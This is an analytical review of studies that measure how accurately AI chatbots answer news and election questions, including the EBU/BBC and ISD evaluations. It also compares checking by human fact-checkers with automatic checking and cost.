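The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a much larger human evaluation with the BBC in May and June 2025. Public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches, and each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. According to the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 271 journalists at the broadcasters judged 2,709 answers without being told which assistant wrote them.

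The journalists rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant added its own opinions. A problem with accuracy was "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader. 45% of the answers had a significant problem on at least one criterion. The title of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), describes this as misrepresentation, but the 45% includes answers whose only fault was to give no source. A breakdown by assistant, calculated partly from the study's counts, shows how much the results depend on the criterion used.

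| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini did worst overall but best on factual accuracy. The last column leaves out misquotations, which the journalists rated separately. With those included, each of the four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of its answers.

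The journalists used their knowledge of the subject or the kind of source to catch several errors. Gemini answered a question about Elon Musk by quoting a comedy segment from Radio France as if it were news. Perplexity claimed that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, but the law neither prohibits nor permits it. Perplexity also changed a trade union leader's phrase "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" inside quotation marks. A checker that compares meanings would probably accept that change, but a journalist can't, because a direct quotation has to match the speaker's words.

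The review process was better at removing false alarms than at finding missed errors. Project teams confirmed that every significant problem was clearly evidenced and correctly classified, but their list would not have included errors that the journalists had overlooked. The journalists also worked for organisations whose reporting the assistants used, and which want AI companies to change how they use it. Hiding the assistants' names prevented favouritism between companies but could not remove the employers' interest in that change.

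The 45% rate can't be applied to general questions because it varied so much by subject. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The rate also describes assistants as they were in mid-2025. In the BBC's own evaluations, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, though the two rounds used slightly different methods. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45% figure, which was by then more than a year old.

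A newer test found much higher accuracy. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* asked six chatbots 150 multiple-choice questions a day for two weeks in February 2026, all based on that day's BBC reporting. Gemini 3 Flash was right 95.6% of the time. Average accuracy was between 88.9% and 91.3% for five of the BBC's regional services but only 79.3% for the Hindi service. The improvement since 2025 is probably real, but its size is unknown because a multiple-choice test allows lucky guesses and doesn't measure sourcing or missing context.

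### Election answers

In June 2026, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies threats to democracy, tested six models on elections in ten US states. For each state they wrote 15 questions that ordinary voters might ask and 5 leading questions based on false or disputed claims. They asked each model every question once in English and once in Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers.

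The ISD researchers compiled full answers to the ordinary questions from official sources, including deadlines and exceptions. A language model compared each response with these reference answers and listed possible faults, and seven analysts then decided the verdicts. Of the 900 English answers, 12% were inaccurate or outdated. Another 16% were correct but left out something a voter might need, bringing the total to 29% after rounding. Only 55% of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete, compared with 71% of the English ones, mostly because the Spanish answers omitted more.

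Other election tests have reported higher rates. Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services* reports that the British think tank Demos found factual errors in about a third of chatbots' answers about elections. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) gives two figures for the same answers in a study by the company Forum AI.

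| Study | What counts as a failure | Share of election answers |
|---|---|---|
| ISD, English | Inaccurate or outdated | 12% |
| ISD, English | Inaccurate, outdated or incomplete | 29% |
| Demos | At least one factual error | 34% |
| Forum AI | At least one factual error | 36% |
| Forum AI | A fault in accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

None of these figures is an error rate for general knowledge. ISD chose its states partly because their election rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so outdated answers were especially likely. It also held the answers to a standard of completeness that wouldn't apply to a question about a capital city. GPT-5.5 had the highest share of accurate and complete English answers, at 89%, and Meta's Muse Spark the lowest, at 61%, but de la Fuente and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they treat the differences between models as indicative.

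One of the errors shows why the analysts' reference answers mattered. In Arizona, voters whose ballot signature can't be verified have a few days after the election to fix the problem. Five of the six models gave the deadline as five business days, which was the old rule. For 2026 it is five calendar days, so a voter who followed the old rule could have been two days late. A majority vote among the models would have accepted the wrong deadline, but anyone who read the current law would have found the error.

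The second case concerns Utah, where a postal ballot has a field for four digits of the voter's identification. The digits are required, but officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When asked directly about the rule, the models mentioned this fallback in 10 of 12 answers. In 36 answers to broader questions about postal voting, they mentioned the digits in 9 and the fallback in only 4. The other five answers stated a true requirement, so a checker that judges one claim at a time would pass them, even though they could have led voters to think a ballot without the digits was void.

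People played a smaller part in judging the 600 answers to leading questions. A language model assigned all the verdicts, and analysts reviewed a 5% sample, or about 30 answers. They put its accuracy at between 92% and 100%, but a sample that small could contain no mistakes even if the model were wrong almost 10% of the time. The model judged that the chatbots refuted the false or misleading claim in 91% of the English answers and 89% of the Spanish ones. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a similar result from a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines.

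As in Full Fact's August test, such results partly reflect earlier work by human fact-checkers, because chatbots can find the many articles already written about well-known false claims. The ISD researchers found that models did less well on vaguer claims. For example, five of the six models failed to refute a claim about "ballot harvesting" (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina.

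### Do ordinary users check?

Most people who use chatbots have no reference answer and little time. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The share of answers that people check is probably lower, because someone who opens a link only once a month can truthfully say they click through.

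Citations can influence people who never open them. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes a survey that found trust in an AI answer depends on the news brands it cites. A reader who sees the BBC's name may therefore trust Perplexity's altered quotation more, although they would have found the change by opening the BBC article.

For *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News*, the BBC studied how people react to errors through a survey and six online workshops, in which 36 people saw AI news summaries containing mistakes such as wrong dates or opinions presented as fact. According to the EBU and BBC, just over a third of UK adults in the BBC's research completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, and 42% said they would trust the original news source less if a summary contained errors. These figures don't measure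 how often people notice errors by themselves.

In a 2023 experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si and colleagues had 80 crowd workers judge whether claims were true, using either a language model's explanations or search results. The people who read explanations were faster and about as accurate overall, but they tended to believe explanations that were wrong.

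Si and colleagues then showed people a model's explanations of both why a claim might be true and why it might be false. People relied less on wrong explanations, but they were still not significantly more accurate than people with search results. Presumably the second argument also raised doubts about some correct explanations. Showing search results together with a model's explanation was no better than showing the search results alone, so the evidence did not cancel out the effect of a persuasive mistake. The models in the experiment are now several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but fluent errors are still a problem. *Critical or Compliant?* found in a 2025 experiment that people were less likely to detect errors in confidently worded explanations.

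The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports more encouraging results. People who researched political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as those who used a search engine. AISI estimates that around one in eight British voters consulted chatbots at the last general election.

The two findings are compatible because a user can be right more often overall and still catch fewer errors. Suppose a chatbot is right on 90 of 100 claims. A user who believes all of them is right on 90 and catches none of the 10 errors. A second user ignores the chatbot, researches every claim and judges 80% of them correctly, whether or not the chatbot was right. That user is right on only 80 claims but catches 8 of the chatbot's errors. Trusting a good chatbot can therefore be sensible for someone who wants to learn about many subjects quickly, but it is a poor way to check a single claim that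 matters.

### People compared with automatic checkers

The biggest difference between human and automatic checking is cost. Annotators for *Factcheck-Bench* needed an hour and a half per answer. At that rate, checking one answer to each of CitizenQuery's 22,000 questions would take 33,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work for one person. The automatic method FineVerify cost about $0.45 per question, including the cost of finding the answer.

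Some human checking also has to be repeated. JournalismAI's *Full Fact* describes the charity's plan to track around 300 pledges in the Labour Party's manifesto. Other organisations that had tried something similar warned that it took too much time and that such projects tended to start strongly and then fade. Reference answers about benefits or voting rules need similar upkeep.

| | Professional fact-checkers | Automatic checkers |
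|---|---|---|
| Cost | Minutes to hours per answer | Usually cents to a few dollars per answer |
| Coverage | Dozens to a few thousand answers | Many thousands, and new answers every day |
| Errors they tend to miss | Rare errors outside the sample, and plausible details they have no reason to doubt | Missing caveats, satire used as fact, and old rules that official pages still repeat |

Many organisations now divide the work between software and people. Full Fact (2025) uses AI to look for false claims across the internet, and small teams of people then decide which to investigate. This gives people time for the difficult judgements, but they never see the false claims that the software misses.

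Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a different role for people, which is to calibrate AI judges. Experts judged a set of answers, and the company adjusted its AI judges until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time. The AI judges could then assess thousands of answers, and they found a factual error in about 30%. If the 86% applies to verdicts about factual errors and holds for new answers, the experts would have disagreed with about 14% of the AI judges' verdicts. The experts could then have found errors in as few as 16% of the answers, if all the disagreements were false alarms, or as many as 44%, if all were missed errors.

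People can also improve an automatic checker by choosing its evidence. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already rated. The models chose from PolitiFact's six ratings, which run from "True" to "Pants on Fire", and struggled to match its fact-checkers. Some mismatches may be due to the scale, since two careful people could disagree about neighbouring ratings. The models did better with curated evidence, but for a new claim someone first has to find and select that evidence.
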